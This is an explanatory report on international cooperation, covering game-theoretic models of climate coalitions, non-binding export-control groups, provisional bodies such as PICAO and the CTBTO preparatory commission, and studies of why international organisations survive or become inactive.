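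Outsiders may also retaliate. Nordhaus (2015) proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on goods from countries outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that his analysis assumes those countries won't retaliate. When outsiders can retaliate, staying out is more often the better choice, however many other countries join.

Penalties can also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett argues that this makes the harsh threats that deep treaties need hard to believe. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) adds that strong trade restrictions may also lack legitimacy. In the model of climate coalitions in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), sanctions on outsiders enlarge the stable coalition, but they help less when members bear half of the losses.

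Instead, a coalition could charge its own members for leaving. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) found that an exit cost can make larger coalitions stable. But states must accept this cost when they join, and a state that doubts the others may refuse.

### What the game leaves out

The states in the game are identical, make one decision and can't pay one another. Real states differ, and a coalition of four would matter much more if it included the United States and China. Real states also deal with one another repeatedly. In theory, patient states can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone cheats, but Barrett notes that this often fails once three or more states can renegotiate after a breach. They would then do better to forgive the cheat and keep cooperating than to carry out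 the threat.

The coalition size of four also depends on the formulas used. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus about small coalitions came from particular mathematical examples. Harstad shows that a coalition can grow if its members also choose how long the agreement lasts. When some countries stay out, the members prefer a short agreement because they hope more countries will join the next one. Short agreements discourage investment and leave everyone worse off, so free riding becomes less attractive.

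People in experiments also cooperate more than such games predict. Kolstad describes a two-player experiment in which each player always earned more by refusing to cooperate. 15% of players cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 4 each, and 70% did when it paid 6. Governments may be less generous than individuals, since they answer to voters who expect them to put national interests first.

The game is therefore poor at predicting how many states will join a particular agreement. It is more useful for showing that a state can have a legal duty without a reason to obey it.

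### Depth or participation?

Founders who can impose only a small penalty have to choose between a demanding agreement with few members and a modest one with many. Suppose the largest credible penalty in the game is 0.07. That is far too small to make all 100 states act fully, but it would be enough if the treaty required only a tenth of full action, because a state would then gain only 0.07 by staying out. A hundred states each doing a tenth achieve as much as ten acting fully, which is more than the four in the small coalition achieve. If the largest credible penalty were only 0.02, the broad treaty could require only about 3% of full action. That would equal about three states acting fully, so the small coalition would do better.

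Barrett favours broad but shallow agreements for problems such as climate change, where spreading the work over more countries lowers its total cost. Harstad likewise explains that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make up for the smaller contribution from each.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often reflects shallow promises. In 1998 they suggested a way around this choice, in which a few states that want deep cooperation start alone and admit others as they become willing to accept demanding rules.

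Suppose seven states prefer rules with depths of 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2. If all seven vote at the start, the state in the middle decides, and the depth is 5. If the first three start alone, the depth is 9. A few years later, the fourth state's firms have adapted, so it wants a depth of 8. Admitting it barely weakens the rules, because the four members want 10, 9, 8 and 8. The European Union has grown from six members to 27 in roughly this way, by requiring newcomers to adopt its existing laws.

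The method works best when a few willing states can do much of the good alone. It is less promising when the least willing state causes most of the problem, since that state may stay outside for decades. The political scientist Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off between depth and breadth depends on all members having to follow the same rule. If they can accept different limits, as in the Montreal Protocol, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the limits on the others.

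### Three coalitions against weapons proliferation

Three non-binding coalitions try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, missiles and related technology. All three began with a small group of states, and each government makes its own decision on each shipment.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Proliferation Security Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975 | 1987 | 2003 |
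| Founders | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| States now | 48 | 35 | More than 100 |
| Main commitment | Sell nuclear goods only under agreed conditions | Restrict exports of missiles and their parts | Help stop suspicious shipments |

Export control differs from the game with 100 states in that a single willing seller can undo the restraint of all the others. A coalition therefore needs nearly all the sellers but can do without most other states, which makes it easier to start small.

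**The Nuclear Suppliers Group** grew out of India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published guidelines in 1978. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, a larger membership agreed to supply buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if they accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on what they bought. The members also agreed to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Up to this point the group fits the advice to start small, although its members deepened their commitments in response to a crisis rather than as part of a plan.

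The guidelines have more force than their legal status suggests, because members write them into national export law. A company that ignores them can face prosecution at home, even though its government has no international duty to prosecute. Governments are harder to restrain. In 2001 Russia shipped reactor fuel to India although nearly all the other members said this broke the guidelines. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full safeguards. China said an earlier contract covered them, but the United States disputed this.

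The clearest test came in September 2008, when the group exempted India from the 1992 condition. The United States wanted the exemption to carry out a nuclear deal with India. The group decides by consensus, so any of its then 45 members could have blocked it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pushed for tighter conditions but agreed under heavy American pressure, after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. India also agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards.

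Here a founder weakened the agreement, rather than the reluctant newcomers Downs, Rocke and Barsoom worried about. This fits Roger's emphasis on power better. It also shows that a veto protects a rule only if the states holding the veto can withstand pressure. A binding treaty would have made the exemption slower and more visible, because changing the treaty would probably have required ratification, but the United States might then have sold to India anyway.

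*Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes how soft law can work against hard law, as well as serve as an alternative or complement to it. Critics of India's exemption saw it as working against hard law, because India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty yet received much of the civilian trade that the treaty offers to states that give up nuclear weapons.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal political understanding that imposes no legal duties, as Vabulas and Snidal note, but its terms are precise. Members should almost never export a complete missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and a long technical list specifies which parts and materials they should control.

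Supporters often credit the Missile Technology Control Regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor II missile programme in the early 1990s. Supplier countries restricted the technology, but Argentina was also short of money, had a new civilian leadership and faced direct American pressure. North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. The regime probably made missiles slower and more expensive to develop for states that needed Western parts, and did little to stop a seller outside it.

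The Missile Technology Control Regime's consensus rule has made it hard to update. The United States wanted looser limits on large drones, which the regime treats much like missiles, but could not persuade all the other members. In 2020 it announced that it would apply the looser limits to slower drones anyway. This did not break international law, because the regime is not legally binding.

The Proliferation Security Initiative followed an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but the United States let the cargo go because it found no legal ground to seize it. President Bush announced the initiative the following May, and 11 governments published its principles that September. States that endorse them say they will search suspicious ships and planes where their own laws and international law already allow it.

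Vabulas and Snidal write that states have been willing to support the Proliferation Security Initiative partly because doing so doesn't bind them to any decision. They credit it with significant seizures, but governments keep most operations secret, so outsiders can't count them reliably. The most famous example is doubtful. In October 2003 a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to Italy. American officials presented this as a success for the initiative, but a former senior American official later said it had been a separate operation. The initiative may have sped up such cooperation through exercises and personal contacts, but navies and customs services had worked together before it existed.

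### When soft rules become binding

Non-binding rules sometimes become law after states have tried them out. In 1989 the UN's food and environment agencies started a voluntary scheme for trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Under its "prior informed consent" procedure, a government received information about a listed chemical and said whether it would accept imports. Exporting countries were supposed to respect the answer. About 150 countries were taking part by 1998, when governments turned the scheme into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. It took effect in 2004 and now has more than 160 parties.

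This step was easier than most because governments had nearly a decade of experience with the procedure and knew roughly what it cost. The treaty also didn't ban any chemical, so exporters could keep selling to countries that agreed to buy.

But the binding version also gave reluctant states the power to block listings, which can limit the rule's reach. Experts played a large part in deciding which chemicals to list under the voluntary scheme, whereas the convention requires the parties to agree by consensus. Since 2006 a few countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos, although the convention's scientific committee recommended listing it.

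The UN Security Council can create binding rules faster. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan publicly confessed to supplying nuclear technology to other countries. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prevent terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must outlaw such trade and control exports of related materials. No parliament had to ratify the resolution, and it binds states that had never joined an export-control group.

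The resolution made export control binding in general, but not the groups' exact rules. It calls for "appropriate" and "effective" controls without adopting the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the missile regime. A committee collects reports and arranges help for states that need it, but it can't punish a state with weak laws. Many governments also objected that 15 Council members were legislating for the whole world.

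The Council went further in particular cases. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, it banned exports to North Korea of items on the supplier groups' technical lists. The lists had been non-binding, but every UN member now had to apply them to exports to North Korea. This step was easy because the lists were precise enough that the Council didn't have to write its own.

Parts of the Proliferation Security Initiative also became binding, through bilateral agreements the United States signed with 11 countries. The agreements set out how the United States can get permission to board ships flying those countries' flags. Two of the countries, Panama and Liberia, register a large share of the world's merchant fleet, so a few agreements covered many ships.

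These cases suggest that non-binding arrangements become binding more easily when states already follow a precise procedure, or when a crisis prompts action by a body that can already issue binding orders. But the cases are all successes, so they make this change look more common than it is. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, at most one informal group in ten had acquired a treaty.

### Can non-binding form be a strength?

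Some scholars and officials think that founders should often keep their agreements non-binding even when they could get a treaty. Governments will accept more exact rules when nobody can use the text against them in court, as the missile regime's technical list suggests. They can also revise the text without approval from dozens of parliaments, and include states that would never ratify a treaty. On this view, national law, customs officers and the threat of lost business already secure most compliance, so an international legal duty would add little.

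The survival of informal groups gives this argument some support. Vabulas and Snidal found that 13% had ended without a replacement, while an earlier study found that 34% of formal organisations had. The informal groups are younger, so they have had less time to end. But they also have no permanent staff with jobs to protect, so governments presumably find the meetings useful. Useful meetings need not change what governments do, and a yearly meeting costs so little that a government may keep attending out of habit.

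A treaty also gives states legal support that an informal group can't. The tobacco convention helped Uruguay defend its packaging rules against a lawsuit, and the ship-boarding agreements give the United States a clear legal basis for asking to search a ship. Non-binding rules are most attractive where governments mainly need to share information and coordinate what they already want to do, and weakest where one member expects to gain a lot by breaking them.

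The most visible advantage of non-binding arrangements is speed. The Proliferation Security Initiative published its principles within about three months of being announced. A treaty that made it a crime to ship unconventional weapons by sea, and set out rules for boarding suspect ships, was adopted in 2005 and took effect in 2010. The treaty did more, so the two are not directly comparable, but five years is a long time to wait for rules on stopping shipments that may already be under way. The same speed also makes rules easy to abandon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed only two meetings, in August and September 2008, to exempt India from a condition it had applied since 1992.

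## Which bodies began work before their legal powers were complete, and what followed?

Governments that want a treaty can start work before they have one. Six bodies or schemes began inspecting, monitoring, writing rules or approving projects before their legal basis was complete.

| | Work began | What was missing | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional aviation organisation | 1945 | A founding treaty in force | 1947 |
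| IAEA safeguards | 1959 | A general duty to accept inspection | 1970, for NPT members |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 1988 | A climate treaty | 1994 |
| Chemical weapons preparatory commission | 1993 | A treaty in force | 1997 |
| Nuclear test-ban preparatory commission | 1996 | A treaty in force | Not yet |
| Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism | 2001 | A protocol in force | 2005 |

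### Aviation rules, 1945 to 1947

The states at the 1944 Chicago conference expected ratification of their aviation convention to be slow, so they also signed an interim agreement. It created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO), which came into existence on 6 June 1945. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, PICAO could last three years at most. It could advise governments on technical matters but could not adopt standards that bound them.

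PICAO still grew quickly. According to ICAO, it had 85 staff in January 1946 and 190 by the end of that year. Its technical experts began meeting in the autumn of 1945 to revise the draft standards from Chicago, using comments from governments. Its council divided the world into ten regions, and states in each region met to work out which airports, weather reports and navigation aids they needed. The North Atlantic was urgent because the armed forces were cutting back the wartime services that civil aircraft also used. In September 1946 a PICAO conference agreed on a network of 13 weather ships there.

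The Chicago Convention took effect on 4 April 1947, and the permanent organisation, ICAO, took over the staff and drafts of its provisional predecessor, PICAO. ICAO's Council adopted its first standards a year later. Without PICAO, those standards would probably have come at least a year later than they did, since drafting would not have started until 1947.

It is much harder to credit PICAO with governments' willingness to follow the standards. Governments wanted international flights and could not run them safely without common rules. They were also used to such rules, because an earlier commission had been writing them since 1922. Albert Roper, ICAO's first secretary general, had run that commission's office.

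### Nuclear inspections before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA began with more legal authority than PICAO because it already had its founding statute, but few states had to accept its inspections. Its first safeguards date from 1959, when Japan obtained three tonnes of natural uranium through the Agency for a research reactor and agreed to checks on how it used the material. The Agency had no general inspection rules until 1961, when its Board wrote some for small reactors. The Board extended them to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them with a fuller system in 1965. The United States opened several of its own reactors to the Agency's inspectors and gradually handed over inspections it had been carrying out under bilateral agreements.

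The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could refer to an existing inspectorate, which must have made their task easier but doesn't explain why they wanted a treaty. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the Soviet Union was anxious to keep West Germany from getting one. The Soviet Union had opposed the Agency's safeguards until about 1963, when its relations with Washington improved and its quarrel with China became open. The superpowers would probably have built an inspectorate in the late 1960s if none had existed.

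Early inspections also led West Germany and Japan to want weaker ones, because they worried that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries and learn commercial secrets. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. This limit later helped Iraq hide its nuclear programme.

### A climate report before a climate treaty

The UN's environment and weather agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel has no founding treaty and cannot oblige a government to do anything. Its scientists assess published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line.

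In its first report, in 1990, the panel said it was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. It predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, and calculated that keeping carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, and governments finished negotiating it in May 1992.

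The report probably helped produce the convention, because governments that had approved its summary could not easily dispute the science in the negotiations. But the same political interest that led to the convention had also helped create the panel. In December 1988, before the panel had assessed anything, the General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible convention. The Montreal Protocol had recently shown that such an agreement was possible, and a severe American drought had put global warming in the news. Some officials, particularly in the United States, also preferred a panel that governments controlled to an independent group of scientists.

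The report did not make the convention demanding either, since the 1992 text set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The panel's influence is clearer in how countries report their emissions. It publishes methods for estimating national emissions from data such as fuel sales and cattle numbers, and the climate treaties require governments to use these methods in their reports.

### Training chemical inspectors before 1997

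In January 1993, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and created a preparatory commission by a separate resolution. The convention could have taken effect as early as January 1995, but it needed 65 ratifications, and the 65th came in October 1996. Meanwhile, the commission rented offices in The Hague, drafted inspection manuals, tested equipment and trained the first inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and inspections began in June. They could start that soon largely because the Preparatory Commission had already trained inspectors. The commission also left the OPCW many disputes over what the convention required, because signatories had little reason to compromise before the convention bound them.

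There is less evidence that the commission's work led states to join or to destroy their weapons. The threat to American chemical exports and foreign funding for Russia are more likely reasons, and the United States had been destroying its own stockpile since 1990.

### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The test-ban treaty's organisation has been without its full legal powers for about thirty years. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and opened for signature in September 1996. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

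But the treaty needs ratification by all 44 states that took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and nine of them have not given it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, though it said it would keep its monitoring stations running.

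The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses the organization's name and does its work, although the organization itself doesn't formally exist yet. The commission had 340 staff and a budget of $139 million in 2025, and had received about $3.1 billion since 1997, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Most of the money has gone on verification, especially a worldwide network of stations. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the state of the network at the end of that year.

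| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where computers pick out possible events and analysts check them. The centre passes the data and its analysis to the signatories. About 2,000 users in 153 states have access, whether or not their governments have ratified the treaty. The CTBTO doesn't rule on whether a state has broken the ban, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

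An underground explosion sends out compression waves, which push and pull the rock, and slower shear waves, which shake it from side to side. The delay between the two gives a rough distance:

distance = delay × (compression speed × shear speed) ÷ (compression speed − shear speed).

If the waves travel at 8 and 4.5 km per second, each second between their arrivals adds about 10.3 km to the distance, so a delay of 70 seconds puts the source about 720 km away. Combining readings from several stations narrows down the location. Explosions usually produce stronger compression waves relative to their shear waves than earthquakes do, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake is a sideways slip.

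The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. For the first, in October 2006, the data centre had 22 detections and could locate the explosion to within 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, in September 2017, it had 189 detections and could locate the explosion to within 109 square kilometres. The improvement came partly from new stations and partly from the size of the sixth test, which shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly as the first.

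Seismic waves can show that an explosion happened but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive gas can prove that, if it leaks out. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in Canada detected xenon consistent with it, and a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. The network found no radioactive gas from the 2009 test.

Detection did not stop North Korea from testing five more times after 2006. Its main value was in letting governments condemn each test and agree on sanctions in the Security Council using data that did not come from American intelligence.

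### What the CTBTO cannot do

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. A state that suspected a nuclear test could then request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council would have to approve. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks and signs of digging. Approval would be harder to get than for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop them.

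The CTBTO has trained about 240 people as stand-in inspectors and held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Namibia agreed to host the next in 2026 after Sri Lanka withdrew. Until the treaty is in force, the trainees can inspect only mock test sites.

The CTBTO's monitoring stations depend on host countries that can be slow to cooperate. The CTBTO wants each of the 89 host countries to sign an agreement that exempts its monitoring equipment from taxes and speeds it through customs. The CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* shows that 39 of these countries, which host 39% of the facilities, have not signed one.

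The commission's funding is also getting tighter. In late 2025 it adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase in cash terms, so inflation of 3% a year would cut what it can buy by nearly 6% over two years. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes funding problems as a threat to monitoring.

A treaty in force would not guarantee funding, though. The OPCW has full legal powers, and its members are legally required to pay dues. Yet *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that it is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States has not paid. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

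### The disputed event at Lop Nur

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The announcement was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the order went to the Department of War, which doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them often, but without a nuclear explosion. The energy secretary said a few days later that the new tests would not involve nuclear explosions either.

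The argument grew sharper on 6 February 2026, when an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called this groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies study that found decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion equivalent to 400 tonnes of TNT could then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

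The CTBTO's network can reliably identify nuclear explosions with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) announced that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. China's ambassador in Vienna relied on this announcement in his rebuttal, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published.

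But on 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added in a second statement that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and it could not tell from its data what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, but the second is much less helpful to China. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the signal had strong compression waves, as an explosion would, but said small earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

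The station in Kazakhstan that recorded the two events belongs to the CTBTO's network, ThePrint reports. The Chinese government used the CTBTO's findings in its defence, although neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. The CTBTO's data therefore matter to governments that have not accepted its legal authority, but they were not good enough to settle this dispute.

An inspection might have settled the US accusation against China if the treaty had been in force in 2020. It would be much less useful now, because argon-37, one of the gases inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, and practically none from 2020 would remain. Even with the treaty in force, the United States would have had to make its accusation within months and find 30 votes for an inspection of a Chinese military site.

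Governments could still investigate future suspicions before the treaty takes effect. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball argues for voluntary measures at former test sites to show that nobody is testing there. Atwood and Winkie report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration is pressing China to exchange visits to nuclear sites. In September, the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its own detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

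### Did the network end nuclear testing?

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty, and North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998. The timing does not support crediting the CTBTO with this change. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, all before the treaty opened for signature and before the network existed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped without signing.

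The best rival explanation is that the end of the Cold War made new weapons designs less urgent, and the large nuclear powers had learned enough from earlier tests to maintain their weapons with computers and non-nuclear experiments. Public opposition had also made testing politically damaging. For these reasons, most governments would have refrained from testing even without any network.

The network may still help the restraint last. A government that knows any large test would be detected is less likely to resume testing out of fear that its rivals are testing secretly. The United States and Russia can watch each other with their own satellites and seismometers, so the network probably matters more to countries that would otherwise have to rely on a great power's word.

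### Carbon credits before the Kyoto Protocol

The Clean Development Mechanism let companies and governments in countries with Kyoto Protocol targets pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count those cuts towards their own limits. Governments set up its board in November 2001, more than three years before the protocol took effect. The board approved methods for measuring cuts and accredited private firms to check projects. In November 2004 it registered the first project, a Brazilian scheme to capture landfill gas.

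Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent:

credits = emissions expected without the project − emissions with it.

Suppose a wind farm replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes. It earns 100,000 credits, and a European company that buys them may emit 100,000 tonnes more. World emissions stay the same, and the cut happens where it is cheapest. But if the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits represent no additional cut, and world emissions rise by 100,000 tonnes.

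The mechanism registered nearly 8,000 projects and issued more than two billion credits. Its early start gave investors tested procedures when the protocol took effect, but its popularity owed more to European law. Most of the demand came from the European carbon market, which from 2005 let companies use these credits instead of some of their own permits. The price of a credit fell from around €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, as companies ran short of uses for them and the EU tightened its rules.

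Later reviews cast doubt on whether most of the projects cut emissions. In a 2016 study for the European Commission, Martin Cames of the Öko-Institut, a German research group, and colleagues judged that 85% of the projects covered were unlikely to deliver real and correctly measured extra cuts, and that only 2% were highly likely to. Raphael Calel and colleagues studied Indian wind farms and estimated that at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway.

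The worst incentives involved HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. Destroying one tonne earned about 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 each, which was far more than the destruction cost. Some plants appear to have produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it.

Buyers and sellers both gained from exaggerating the cuts, so the mechanism might have had the same faults even if it had started later. But by the time researchers had measured them, thousands of investors had planned around the rules. Starting early gives a body time to learn, but also creates businesses that lose money when the body corrects its mistakes.

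### What early work could and could not supply

The clearest benefit in these cases is the time saved. PICAO had draft standards ready and the chemical weapons commission had trained inspectors, so their successors could act soon after the treaties took effect. Somebody had to write the standards and train the inspectors, so this benefit doesn't depend on any theory about how states behave. The saving was large because both treaties took effect within a few years.

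Starting early also gave governments practical benefits. Signatories of the test-ban treaty receive earthquake data that can help with tsunami warnings, and their scientists use the network for research. These benefits may be why so many signatories have kept paying for an organisation whose treaty might never take effect. They may also slightly weaken the incentive to ratify, since signatories get the data whether or not they do, but the states whose ratification matters most have had stronger reasons not to ratify.

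None of these bodies gained legal powers just by doing its job well. Governments had written ICAO's and the OPCW's powers into treaties before their provisional bodies began work, and needed only to ratify those treaties. The IAEA's wider powers came from a new treaty that the superpowers wanted for their own reasons. The IPCC has never gained binding powers.

The American position on the test ban is the best evidence that early work doesn't win over a reluctant great power. When the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, opponents argued that other states could cheat without detection and that American weapons might become unreliable without tests. The CTBTO then built most of its monitoring network, and the National Academies' 2012 study found that both monitoring and the upkeep of American weapons had greatly improved. Better monitoring partly answered the objection about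 cheating, but no president has put the treaty to another vote, which would need the support of 67 senators.

### The cases that nobody remembers

These six cases make starting early look more successful than it is. Five led to a permanent body or a working treaty system and the sixth has survived for three decades, but people rarely write histories of provisional bodies that closed without result. Suppose thirty bodies start early and thirty wait for their treaties, and six in each group succeed. A historian who studied only the six successful early starters would think that starting early always works, even though both groups succeeded at the same rate.

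The UN Atomic Energy Commission spent three years on technical reports about controlling nuclear energy but never produced a treaty. In the early 1990s, government experts examined 21 possible ways to verify the biological weapons ban, but the negotiations that followed collapsed in 2001.

The closest counterexample is the preparatory commission for the International Seabed Authority, which was to manage mining on the deep ocean floor. The commission met from 1983 to 1994, drafted detailed mining rules and registered the first companies and states that wanted to explore. But the United States and other rich countries objected to terms in the underlying treaty, including the compulsory transfer of mining technology. In 1994 governments rewrote those terms in a separate agreement, which made much of the commission's drafting obsolete. Most of the rich countries then joined the treaty, but the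 United States still has not.

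## Does early activity cause influence and compliance?

Six case histories can't show whether starting early helped, because they leave out most of the bodies that failed. Comparing many bodies that started early with many that waited would be more informative, but none of the studies below does that. They measure how long organisations last, how much they produce, or what governments do once a court starts investigating, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether early work makes a body influential and its members compliant.

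A body can survive and produce output without influence or compliance. The invented Dam Inspection Group, for example, could survive for decades and post every result on time while insurers ignored the results and owners left their dams unrepaired.

### Support can cause both

Governments fund and staff the bodies they already support and are also more likely to follow those bodies' rules. Active bodies would therefore tend to have more compliant members even if their activity had no effect.

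Suppose ten bodies have strong support and ten have weak support. Members follow 90% of a strongly supported body's rules and 40% of a weakly supported body's rules, regardless of when it starts work. Eight of the strongly supported bodies start early, but only two of the weakly supported ones do. Average compliance is then 80% for the early starters and 50% for the rest. This gap of 30 percentage points arises only because more of the early starters have strong support.

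Comparing bodies with equal support would remove this gap, but researchers can't observe support directly. They often estimate it from how similarly the members vote at the UN, which is a poor guide to how much a government cares about dams. The finding that treaties have larger effects at signature has the same weakness.

Compliance can also cause activity, which is reverse causation in the strict sense. A government with nothing to hide is more willing to let inspectors in, so inspectors may make most of their visits where compliance was already high. The bias runs the other way for a criminal court, which investigates where the killing is worst, so a simple comparison could make its investigations look harmful.

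### Which organisations survive

Of 561 international organisations created since 1815, 218 have ceased to exist, according to figures cited in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020). About half of the 218 ended within twenty years of their founding. The risk fell over an organisation's first few decades and levelled off at around fifty years.

If early work helps a body survive its first years, when the risk of dying is highest, the benefit could be large. But the fall in average risk with age doesn't show that organisations get stronger, because the weaker ones tend to die sooner. Suppose half of 100 new organisations have a 1% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 10% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, about 41 of the stronger organisations and 6 of the weaker ones remain, so the average risk is down to about 2.2%,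 although each survivor's own risk hasn't changed.

Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 to find features that help organisations survive. They chose most of them at random within each region and policy field and added a few prominent ones, such as the UN. By the end, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had become part of another organisation and 89 were still operating. GATT therefore did not count as a death, because the World Trade Organization replaced it.

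The clearest difference was in staff. Debre and Dijkstra estimated how each feature changed an organisation's risk of dying in a given year, allowing for such things as wars between members, their wealth and their voting at the UN. For organisations with more than 50 staff, their estimate for the years since 1945 was

relative risk = e^(−2.22) ≈ 0.11.

A large organisation thus had about 11% of a small one's yearly risk of dying. The 95% range is wide, from 2% to 59%, because only four large organisations in the sample died, one of them before 1945. Size does not guarantee survival, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

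Large secretariats may help organisations survive. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency lobbied other governments to give more. But major powers may give more staff to the organisations they want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and don't choose between the two explanations.

Their staff figures also have weaknesses. They classified each organisation by size only once, usually from its latest figures, so one that shrank before it died could look as if it had always been small. This probably isn't a large error, because they checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations had crossed the 50-staff line. Missing data is a bigger concern. They could find exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and they counted an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Obscure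 organisations that died long ago are the most likely to have left no such sign, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals can speed an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can lead to reform or make the organisation more resilient. This suggests that members' support doesn't fully explain why organisations survive.

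### Organisations that meet but achieve little

An organisation can survive without making progress on its goals. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 economic organisations from the years 1948 to 2013 into three groups. All of them aimed at free trade among their members. Gray used a standard economic model to predict how much the members would trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language:

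trade gap = actual trade − predicted trade.

Gray classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it was still operating but its members traded less than predicted. It was dead if a yearbook of international organisations described it as inactive or no longer listed it. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

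The Mano River Union, made up of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, began meeting more often in 1992, but trade among its members stayed low, so Gray reclassified it from "dead" to "zombie". The region was at war at the time, so the case doesn't show that meetings are useless in better conditions.

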